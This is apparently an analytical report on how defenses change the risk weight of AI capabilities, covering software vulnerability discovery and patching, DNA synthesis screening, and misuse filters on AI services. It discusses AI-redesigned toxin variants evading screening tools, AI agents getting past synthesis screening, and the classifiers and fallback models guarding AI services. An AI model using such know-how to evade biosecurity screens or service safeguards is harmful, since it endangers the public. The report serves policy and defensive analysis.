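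Details of a software flaw sometimes become public before it is fixed. By convention, finders keep them secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The AI developer Anthropic plans to shorten the period to 30 days for serious flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) reports that since October 26 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because they receive so many. Once a flaw's details are public, attackers no longer need to discover it, and skill at writing an exploit from a description matters more.

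A flaw stops contributing to a live pathway only when users install the fix, which happens one machine at a time. If the owners of 100,000 vulnerable servers patch 95% of them within a month, 5,000 remain vulnerable. At the attack rate in SaferAI's small-firm ransomware model, ransomware groups would need over two years to attack them all.

Patching can be slow. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), published in *Infosecurity Magazine* in October 2026, reports a finding by the rating company Moody's that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026), published the same month, reports a finding by the security company Rapid7 that an average of three days pass before attackers exploit a serious flaw. The two companies studied different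 sets of flaws, and Rapid7's average covers only flaws that attackers exploited. Even so, the gap between three days and three months suggests that many users stay exposed long after attacks begin.

Companies have a reason to delay installing a patch, because it can break the systems it is meant to protect. Jeremie Harris, head of the AI security company Gladstone AI, said in November 2026 that rapid fixes can cause disruptions, according to EconoTimes. His warning is general, so it can't support an estimate of how much damage hurried patches do. As a hypothetical example, suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $2 million, an expected loss of $20,000. Two weeks of testing would prevent the outage but leave the company open to an attack that costs $5 million. If the chance of an attack in those weeks is 0.1%, the expected loss from waiting is $5,000, and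 the company should test. If faster attackers raise the chance to 1%, the expected loss from waiting rises to $50,000, and the company should install the patch immediately.

### What Project Glasswing found

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public. The project aimed to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable models. It provides unusually detailed figures on how many flaws get from each stage of this process to the next.

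Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Separately, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws there and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Human reviewers, most of them at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were high or critical.

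Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and that they had patched 75 of them, or 14%. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Anthropic may have overrated some of the 530, because it used the model's own severity rating when no human had assessed a flaw. Cornelißen mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

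Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this average includes only flaws that maintainers had already patched. It will probably rise as they get to the harder ones.

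Organizations that fix their own code patched flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Security, a scanning product based on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The handover from finders to maintainers was therefore the slow part of the open-source work, and checking findings more carefully beforehand may help. Cornelißen's much smaller scanning project verifies every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects.

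### Why the November counts differ

Two totals for the project's fixes circulated in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, and EconoTimes later reported 629 patched flaws. Both numbers come from data that Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2, but they measure different things.

| Count | Number | What it covers |
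|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every possible flaw that Claude models flagged, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside firms checked, confirming 6,009 |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to the maintainers of 680 projects, 3,225 of them without an outside check |
| Patched upstream | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 | Entries with that status in Anthropic's public list of findings |

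The ledger has 7,349 entries. Each starts as a hash, a string of characters that hides the finding but lets anyone verify later that Anthropic had already recorded it. An entry identifies the project and the type of flaw only after the disclosure period ends, although VulnCheck describes all 7,349 as public. Poireault lists 4,866 as reported but not marked fixed, 217 as fixed, 193 as not yet reported, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn.

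Cornelißen compared the two sources and concluded that the 217 are part of the 629. The other 412 are flaws that maintainers have patched but the ledger does not yet list as "fixed". The disclosure rules may explain the gap, since Anthropic normally withholds details for about 45 days after a patch. If the status changes only when Anthropic publishes the details, the ledger will lag behind the actual fixes. That would partly explain why, as VulnCheck observed, the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2.

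The better count of released patches is 629, or 12% of the 5,087 reported flaws. Reported flaws are the right comparison because maintainers cannot fix the thousands of candidates that nobody has told them about. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list at the time, gives the matching figure for May as 97 out of 1,596, or 6%. The other May figure, 75 out of 530, covered only serious flaws. The patched share thus doubled, while the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

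Many of the 4,458 may be harmless. Anthropic says the reports it sent without an outside check may include false positives. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six others as low severity. Anthropic's published confirmation rate of 94.2% applies only to the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, a sixth of the total.

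VulnCheck also misreads the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Findings that match an issue already known elsewhere count as withdrawn. The duplicates are therefore evidence of repeated work inside the project, and they explain why some of its totals fell in November.

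Both companies have a commercial interest in how the project looks. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as Cornelißen points out, ends its post by advertising its products. Anthropic sells the models and a scanning service. VulnCheck's broader point, that far more vulnerabilities have been found than fixed, holds with either company's count.

Both counts also exclude the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, and the more than 18,000 security issues that Anthropic says it has fixed in its internal systems. Together these could easily outnumber the open-source patches. Neither count covers installation, and Anthropic cautions that a released patch may not be widely installed. The known patches have therefore closed at most 629 of these reported flaws in practice, and probably far fewer.

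### What a negative time to exploit means

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, calculates the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw. This mean time to exploit was 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 in 2024. Kutscher (2026) reports an estimate of minus 7 for 2025 in *M-Trends 2026* and interprets it to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

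The mean time from patch to exploitation can be negative even if attackers exploited most flaws only after a patch came out. If they exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and one flaw 115 days before it, the mean is minus 7 days. A negative mean shows that zero-days were a substantial part of what Mandiant saw, or that attackers had used some of them for a long time.

The same example shows why the mean is a poor measure of how well defenders are doing. If users installed patches so quickly that attackers gave up on the nine patched flaws, only the zero-day would remain in the sample. The mean would fall to minus 115 even though attackers were exploiting a tenth as many flaws. The mean also excludes flaws that nobody exploited, which are nearly all flaws, and it can change when investigators discover an old attack.

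The 70-day fall since 2018 provides little evidence about AI's effect, because 64 days of it had already happened by 2024, well before models like Mythos Preview. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organizational failures. Attackers were already getting better at finding unknown flaws, or more willing to pay for them, without much help from AI.

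There have been some signs of change since then. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. Townsend reports that Rapid7 saw AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. This could be an underestimate, because an attacker who writes an exploit with AI may leave no trace of the AI on the victim's machines.

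Mandiant's time to exploit is a single mean that mixes zero-days with other exploited flaws. It would be more useful for a risk model if Mandiant separately published the share of exploited flaws that were zero-days and the median delay for the rest. The share would help set the weight for discovering flaws, and the delay would help set the weight for turning patches into attacks.

### Disclosed flaws and exploited flaws in 2026

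Each publicly disclosed flaw normally gets an entry in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The number of entries has grown much faster than expected. In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicted about 59,000 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (SecureWorld, *FIRST Forecast*, 2026). It later raised the forecast to about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026), but the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) total 106,057 from January through November, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. They rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November.

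Known exploitation has grown more slowly than the number of disclosed flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), flaws it has confirmed were used in attacks. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), another Talos analysis, reports that by the end of September CVE entries were up 105% on the year before and KEV entries 37%. KEV entries had grown 30% the previous year, so their growth sped up only slightly in 2026. The contrast is sharper in Microsoft's monthly releases, which averaged about 100 flaws before June. September's release had 975 flaws, of which attackers had exploited three. October's had 1,415, of which they had exploited one, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

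The surge looks less dangerous by these ratios than by the headline count, and that impression is mostly right. But there are several problems with using the ratios to estimate risk weights.

Talos published the October figure on the day Microsoft released the patches, so it can include zero-days but not attacks that criminals later developed from the patches. Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks exploitation, advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number disclosed. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which has increased the number of entries regardless of how many flaws exist, and a catalogue's dates show when it listed a flaw, not when attacks began. Counts also vary by catalogue. Zero Day Clock combines several and counts 674 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or 84 a month, while Google's researchers count 18 a month for the same period.

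The share of flaws that attackers exploit can also fall while the danger grows. If AI reveals 50,000 extra flaws that no criminal would bother with, the share drops and nobody is safer. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, makes a similar complaint about counting the bugs fixed in each update, since some are much easier to exploit than others. (Many defenders therefore set their priorities with daily scores that predict exploitation.)

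VulnCheck's finding that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic is similarly ambiguous. The count could be low because the flaws were of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck infers, or because maintainers patched dangerous flaws before attackers found them. To know which, one would need to know how hard each flaw was to exploit and how quickly users installed the fix.

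*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports exploitation figures from Google's researchers. Attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. The averages for zero-days were eight and 11. If the zero-days are part of the larger count, flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch rose from 2.5 a month to seven, which accounts for most of the increase.

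### Whether discovery has lost weight

One view is that finding unknown flaws is becoming less valuable to attackers because defenders are leaving fewer to find. Dontje argues that AI is working through decades of old code, and that disclosures will level off and then decline once maintainers have fixed the backlog and developers check new code with AI before releasing it. Disclosures also jumped and then subsided in the past when researchers learned to recognize new types of flaw. deSouza's *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026) likewise predicts that code will become harder to exploit than ever, after a dangerous transition.

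Anthropic argued the opposite in May, saying that the risk weight of vulnerability discovery has risen for now because the same models that help defenders will help attackers, and thousands of known flaws have no patch. It warned that similarly capable models would soon be widely available.

The disagreement depends on how much AI speeds up attackers and what share of flaws defenders close. Suppose attackers search at random among the exploitable flaws in a product. If AI makes them m times as productive and defenders have closed a fraction f of the flaws, attackers will find m × (1 − f) times as many usable flaws as before, so they are better off if f is below 1 − 1/m. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast. If attackers gained a factor of ten, defenders would have to close 90% of the flaws to offset it. A flaw counts as closed only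 once users have installed the patch. The known fix rate for Anthropic's open-source reports is 12%, and that includes fixes users have not yet installed.

The real threshold is probably lower than 90%, because searches are not random. Attackers and defenders who use similar tools are likely to find the same flaws first, so each fix probably removes a flaw that attackers would have found. There is some evidence that different defenders find the same flaws. In June, VulnCheck found that maintainers had apparently patched some of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. It also noted that the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report. Nobody has published a similar estimate for attackers.

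Firefox gives reason to doubt that the supply of undiscovered flaws will run out soon. Mozilla used an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for flaws in version 148, then found more than ten times as many in version 150 with Mythos Preview. Even after one model has searched a program thoroughly, the next may find many more flaws, so the supply depends on the best available model as well as the amount of code. Attackers benefit if they get the better model before defenders have finished using it.

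Google's counts allow a rough estimate of how the weights have changed, if we assume that every exploited flaw causes equal harm and consider only two abilities, discovering unknown flaws and turning patches into attacks. The weight of discovery would have fallen from 0.76 (8/10.5) in 2025 to 0.61 (11/18) in the first eight months of 2026, while its absolute contribution would have risen by 38%. Both views would then be partly right. Attackers are exploiting more unknown flaws than before, but the weight of discovery has fallen because they are exploiting patched flaws at nearly three times the earlier rate.

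The weight of discovery falls from 2025 to 2026 even if zero-days and patched flaws are not equally harmful, as long as the ratio of their harms stays fixed. If a patched flaw causes twice as much harm as a zero-day, because more criminals can use it, the weight falls from 0.62 to 0.44. If a zero-day causes five times as much harm as a patched flaw, the weight falls from 0.94 to 0.89. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The averages imply 96 zero-days among 126 exploited flaws in 2025 and 88 among 144 in 2026, and those shares differ by about 2.7 standard errors.

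But the estimate could be wrong. Google sees only part of the exploitation, and zero-days are harder to detect than attacks on known flaws, so some from 2026 will come to light later. Rosendahl's figures also point slightly the other way. Of the 2026 flaws in the KEV catalogue, 29% entered it on the day of publication, up two percentage points from 2025. Both sets of figures mostly predate the sharpest rise in disclosures, so they don't include the effects of the autumn's patches.

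Attackers also exploit old flaws, for which discovery and patch analysis matter little. About a third of the exploited flaws in Rosendahl's figures have CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier. An attacker who uses a year-old flaw can often reuse existing exploits. AI may help such attackers reach more victims, but a test of how well a model discovers flaws would not measure that.

### Data that would decide the question

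Researchers would first need to know, for each successful attack, whether a patch existed at the time and whether the victim had installed it. They could then divide attacks, and the harm from them, among unknown flaws, newly patched flaws and old ones. Companies such as Mandiant and Rapid7 already investigate thousands of incidents, but the published averages do not break them down this way. Attackers got in through an exploit in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, so researchers could also use the same records to work out how much of the total risk depends on patching.

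They would also need installation curves, which show the share of vulnerable machines still unpatched after a day, a week or a month. If AI cut the time between a patch and an attack from 30 days to three, the effect would be small for a browser that updates itself overnight and large for a hospital's network equipment. The curves would show which of these cases is typical.

The most direct evidence would be how often attackers find the same flaws as defenders. Anthropic's ledger could help measure this because its hashes prove when the company recorded each finding. Once the details are public, researchers can check whether the zero-days that attackers used were already in the ledger. Frequent matches would mean that attackers and defenders are finding flaws from the same pool, that faster fixes would leave attackers fewer flaws to use, and that the risk weight of discovery should fall as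 the backlog shrinks. Almost no matches after thousands of entries would mean that there are many more flaws than defenders have found, and that fixes would barely reduce the value of discovery.

Comparing products would help separate the effect of fixes from the effect of better attackers. If fixes are reducing the value of discovery, zero-day attacks should decline earlier in software that defenders have scanned heavily and users update quickly, such as Firefox, than in software with neither advantage. If attacks rise equally in both, attackers are improving faster than fixes can compensate. If zero-days decline in the scanned software but attacks on patched flaws rise, the risk weight is moving from discovery to patch analysis and speed.

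## DNA synthesis screening

Most of the evidence on DNA synthesis screening comes from tests in which researchers submit hazardous sequences to the software that DNA companies use and see how many it flags. Researchers rely on tests because there are almost no real attempts at misuse to count. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Researchers can study software patches by counting break-ins, because criminals attack companies thousands of times a year. The best-known screening test found a serious gap, and the software's makers closed most of it within months.

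### What a provider checks

A laboratory that needs a particular gene usually orders it from a company, called a provider, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. A provider that screens will check both the order and the customer before making the DNA.

Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of genes from known pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews close matches. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes. The provider also checks that the customer's identity and institution are genuine and that the stated purpose is plausible. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order a gene that the software flags. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* adds that providers can report suspicious customers to the police, so screening may deter people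 as well as stop orders.

Governments list dangerous organisms and toxins but not the sequences that belong in a screening database, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has been compiling those sequences, and in 2025 it set up a separate body to develop the list with outside experts. Changes to the list can make a screen stronger or weaker even if the software stays the same.

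Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond sequence similarity* that screening is meant to rule out danger, but that comparing a sequence with known hazards can rule out only those hazards and their close variants. The comparison also raises false alarms, because it flags harmless genes that come from a regulated organism.

### Why synthesis is a bottleneck

A design on a computer cannot poison or infect anyone until somebody makes the molecule. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls DNA synthesis the "digital-to-physical bottleneck" and concludes that AI has so far helped mainly with the digital side.

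In a randomized trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another study, of computer-based biological tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. According to a later analysis, trials like the first understate the risk because people exaggerate how much hands-on skill the work requires. If that is right, getting the DNA is an even more important bottleneck, because an attacker who has it faces fewer remaining obstacles.

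To see how a screen changes the weights, suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to obtain a known hazard by ordering its DNA, and the laboratory work afterward succeeds 10% of the time. They make another 1,000 attempts without ordering DNA, which takes much harder laboratory work and succeeds 0.1% of the time. Every success does the same harm. Real attempts are far rarer, but only the proportions affect the weights.

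If no provider screens orders, they all go through and the attackers succeed 101 times. Acquisition, the ability to get a hazardous order filled, gets no weight because everyone already has it, and laboratory skill gets all the weight. If every provider uses a screen that misses 3% of hazardous orders, the attackers succeed four times, three with ordered DNA and one without. Acquisition then has an elasticity of 0.75 and laboratory skill has one of 1, which gives weights of 0.43 and 0.57.

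The screen prevents 96% of the harm, but it also gives risk weight to the ability to get past screening, which would have none if nobody screened. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed the median expert on a set of tasks that included getting past synthesis screening.

They also sort biological AI capabilities into risk tiers that depend on context. They rate protein design as a moderate risk by itself and a higher one when the user also has access to synthesis. The tiers are rules of thumb, but they depend on defenses in the same way that calculated weights do.

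### What happened when AI redesigned hazardous proteins

Screening software flags sequences that resemble known threats, so it could miss a dangerous protein with an unfamiliar sequence. In October 2023, two Microsoft researchers, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, began testing whether AI had made it possible to create such a protein. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025), published in *Science*, reports the results.

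The team used openly available AI software to redesign 72 hazardous proteins, including toxins and proteins that help viruses infect people. It produced about 76,000 variants, each meant to keep the original protein's structure while changing much of its sequence. The team then ran the variants through four screening tools and used computer predictions to identify those more likely to work like the originals.

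The tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One tool flagged only about 23% of them, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025). The team shared the problem confidentially with the tools' makers, most of whom issued patches. After patching, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that were more likely to work, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. Ticong gives an average of 72% for all variants.

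The 23% detection rate is one tool's result for all variants, while the 97% rate is an average across tools for the most worrying variants, so it would be misleading to say that patches raised detection from 23% to 97%. The patched tools still missed 3% of the most worrying variants and 28% of all variants. Roughly nine-tenths or more of the missed variants must therefore have been ones computationally predicted to be less likely to work.

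These percentages depend on computer predictions, because nobody made the proteins. If many of the variants predicted to be unlikely to work do work, the patched tools miss a larger share of real hazards than 3%. If few redesigned proteins work at all, the original gap was less dangerous than it looked. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins points toward the second possibility. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, take it as evidence that the software may not be able to design proteins that still work and also differ enough to get past patched tools.

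In 2026, they tested whether the four patched tools could recognize short pieces of redesigned genes, cutting 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 pieces. Two of the tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 DNA letters without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the versions they replaced. At that length, the tools still scored only about 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The test also used only redesigned variants that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole, so it provides little evidence about the variants that the tools had missed.

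Adding a third route to the invented example shows how the gap and the patch changed the weights. Attackers also make 1,000 attempts with redesigned versions of the hazard, 20% of which work. The unpatched screen misses 77% of these orders and the patched one misses 3%. The rest of the example stays the same.

| Situation | Expected successes | Weight of design skill | Weight of acquisition | Weight of laboratory skill |
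|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot yet redesign the hazard | 4 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| AI can redesign it, screen unpatched | 19.4 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| AI can redesign it, screen patched | 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The weight on design skill rises from zero to 0.29, then falls to 0.07. A system that excelled at protein design would have looked much more dangerous, relative to other systems, in the middle period than after it.

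The true weight rose when the design software became good enough to exploit the gap, but nobody noticed at the time. Researchers later corrected the estimate when they found the gap, and the patch then lowered the true weight. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the team spent ten months developing the patch and distributing it to DNA companies around the world. An organization that updated its weights once a year could have missed the peak, or measured during those months and kept using the peak value long after the patch.

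The weight of design skill may rise again. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* predicts that similarity-based screening will become less effective as design software improves. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which presents the free screening system SecureDNA, also expects a gradual decline but says screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years. Horvitz has suggested updating screening tools continually, as Microsoft does with Windows. The weight would then rise and fall as designers and screeners overtook each other.

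### Screening by what a protein does

A more lasting solution would be to check what a protein does, even when its sequence is unfamiliar. Abel and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle because a protein has to fold into a stable shape and fit its target precisely, so very few sequences can perform any given function. AI models can learn what those sequences have in common.

A screening tool would only have to rule out specific harmful functions, one at a time, rather than work out what every protein does. For each function, a small model would classify a sequence as clearly safe, probably harmful or too uncertain to clear, and an expert would review anything not clearly safe. Abel and colleagues would start with toxins, because researchers know a lot about how they work and laws already control many of them. Abel and colleagues expect the best systems to combine similarity-based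 and function-based screening. As of July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues knew of no function-based system ready for everyday use.

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) tested whether a screening system could recognize toxins from a family of animals after learning only from toxins of other families. Hasan used 200 known toxins and 400 harmless proteins, and held back all the toxins from one family at a time, such as the pit vipers or a family of tarantulas. The system combined similarity to known toxins with two signals based on a written description of each protein: a hazard rating from five language models, and a measure of how closely the description resembled those of known toxins.

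Across ten families, the system missed none of the 138 held-out toxins and wrongly flagged one of 276 harmless proteins. Similarity alone flagged every harmless protein, because its threshold had to be set very low to keep misses below the chosen limit.

The result is weaker than it sounds, partly because one family had only five toxins. A system that misses 45% of toxins would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. Hasan's ceilings for the expected miss rate in each family range from 24% to 49%. They are high mainly because each held-back family differs from the data used to set the threshold, and Hasan concedes that the method only approximates this difference.

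A bigger problem is that the two successful signals are based on descriptions from a public database, not on the sequence. The same database's keywords also determine which proteins count as toxins. Recognizing a toxin from an expert's description is much easier than recognizing one from an unlabeled order. Hasan did not test orders with deliberately misleading descriptions.

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested a classifier that uses the sequence. It caught 72% of harmless stand-ins for toxins that it had not seen before (95% confidence interval 43% to 89%) and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the other proteins. In *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) tested three programs that predict whether two proteins will bind, using 13 well-known cases of a virus attaching to a human cell. Each program missed between four and six. These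 programs were not built for screening, but the result suggests that viral proteins will be harder to screen by function than toxins.

In the three-route example, a screen that missed no redesigned orders would reduce the weight of design skill to zero. If it missed 28%, as the *BioFirewall* classifier did with its stand-ins, the weight would be 0.24. If it missed 49%, the highest of Hasan's ceilings, the weight would be 0.27, almost as high as with the unpatched screen. *CRC-Screen* could therefore support any weight from 0 to 0.27. The published results do not yet justify lowering the weight.

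False alarms will also limit how strict a provider can make such a screen. A provider that receives 100,000 harmless orders a year and wrongly flags 1.1% of them has to review about 1,100 harmless orders, perhaps in a year with no dangerous ones. If the provider relaxes the threshold to save staff time, more redesigned hazards will get through and the risk weight of design skill will rise.

### Why coverage matters as much as accuracy

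A screen protects only against orders placed with providers that use it. Ticong reported in 2025 that some still did not screen at all.

Suppose a screen catches 97% of hazardous orders, and the providers using it handle 80% of the market. An attacker who picks a provider at random, in proportion to market share, has an 80% chance of facing the screen. The chance that the order goes through is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 1, or 22.4%. If every provider used the same screen, the chance would be 3%.

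| Attacker's choice of provider | Screen at 80% of the market | Screen everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.4% | 3% |
| Seeks an unscreened provider | 100% | 3% |

When screening covers 80% of the market, an attacker who picks a provider at random has a 22.4% chance of obtaining the DNA. Making the screen perfect would lower that chance only to 20%, while extending the existing screen to the rest of the market would lower it to 3%. A more accurate screen makes no difference to an attacker who can find a provider that doesn't screen.

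A patch also achieves less when screening coverage is incomplete. In the three-route example, where every provider screened, the patch cut expected successes by 76%, from 19.4 to 4.6. With 80% coverage and attackers who choose providers at random, it would cut them by 30%, from 39.7 to 27.9. If attackers can find unscreened providers, they have no reason to redesign anything, and laboratory skill gets all the weight, as it would without screening.

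An attacker who knows which providers are lax is more likely to succeed than one who picks at random, so it helps to keep attackers uncertain. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal that by 2030 a malicious customer should not be able to tell easily which providers might let an order through. Its other targets are for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of providers to identify hazardous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% refers only to providers that screen, meeting both targets exactly would leave 28% of companies with inadequate screening or none. Those companies might be small and handle much less than 28% of orders, but an attacker could still seek them out.

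### The law in December 2026

Laws affect coverage more directly than accuracy, and US policy has changed direction twice in three years. In April 2024, the White House issued a framework that required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from companies that screened. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that an executive order of May 5, 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came 18 months later.

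The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening dates from November 5, 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes its terms from a report in *Science*. Federally funded researchers must buy from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so they will not all apply until October 2027. The policy covers sequences of at least 50 base pairs. The 2024 framework set the minimum at 200 and planned to lower it to 50 by October 2026.

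The policy binds federally funded researchers, who are the least likely to be attackers. It will stop a malicious customer without federal funding only if suppliers that want federal business decide to screen all their orders. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes they will, according to 王. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should close the gap.

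The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to anyone in the United States to screen orders and customers, help detect suspicious patterns across providers, and submit to audits and unannounced tests. Violations could cost a company up to $750,000. The government would have to review the rules at least every two years. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in January 2026, and Congress has not passed it. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

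Other governments are moving in the same direction. The United Kingdom has published guidance for providers, and the European Union is considering a proposed Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want American customers. But *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* observes that the British, American, European and New Zealand frameworks all still focus on lists of known agents. Even if such laws brought every provider up to the same standard, screening could still miss unfamiliar proteins.

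Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory, are harder to regulate because no outside provider sees the order. Chan and colleagues recommend building tamper-resistant screening into the machines and updating it regularly. The November policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require them to, a weakness that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王's report. S. 3741 would cover companies that make, distribute or resell the machines. As more laboratories make their own DNA, screening could cover a smaller share of the DNA being made, even if every provider continues to screen.

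Rules can also weaken without anyone repealing them. According to 王, the November policy gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, much of the work of implementing it but not enough money to do so. If the agency cannot check suppliers, some may stop screening carefully, and a modeler who relied on the policy's text would overestimate coverage. A future president could also replace the policy, as happened to the 2024 framework, whereas only Congress could repeal a law such as S. 3741. In the coverage example, if providers with a tenth of the market stopped screening, the random attacker's chance of success would rise from 22.4% to 32.1%, even if AI and the screening software stayed the same.

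## Misuse filters and monitoring on AI services

Safeguards on an AI service withhold help, whereas a software patch removes a flaw and a DNA screen withholds a material. These safeguards leave the attacker's target as vulnerable as before, so someone who gets equally good help elsewhere faces no extra obstacle. How much a filter lowers a capability's risk weight therefore depends on the model, the user's level of access, how often the filter fails, and whether an unfiltered equivalent exists.

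### What developers attach to a service

| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests |
| Classifiers | Separate programs read requests and answers and stop the ones that look dangerous |
| Account checks | The developer verifies who a customer is |
| Tiered access | Vetted customers get abilities that the general public does not |
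| Usage review and bans | Staff and software look for misuse in past sessions, and the developer closes the accounts responsible |

Trained refusals and classifiers together make up a misuse filter, which acts before the user gets an answer. Review and bans act afterward.

When classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, the service usually passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). In that case, a modeler should assume that the blocked user has access to the weaker model, which may also refuse, rather than no AI at all.

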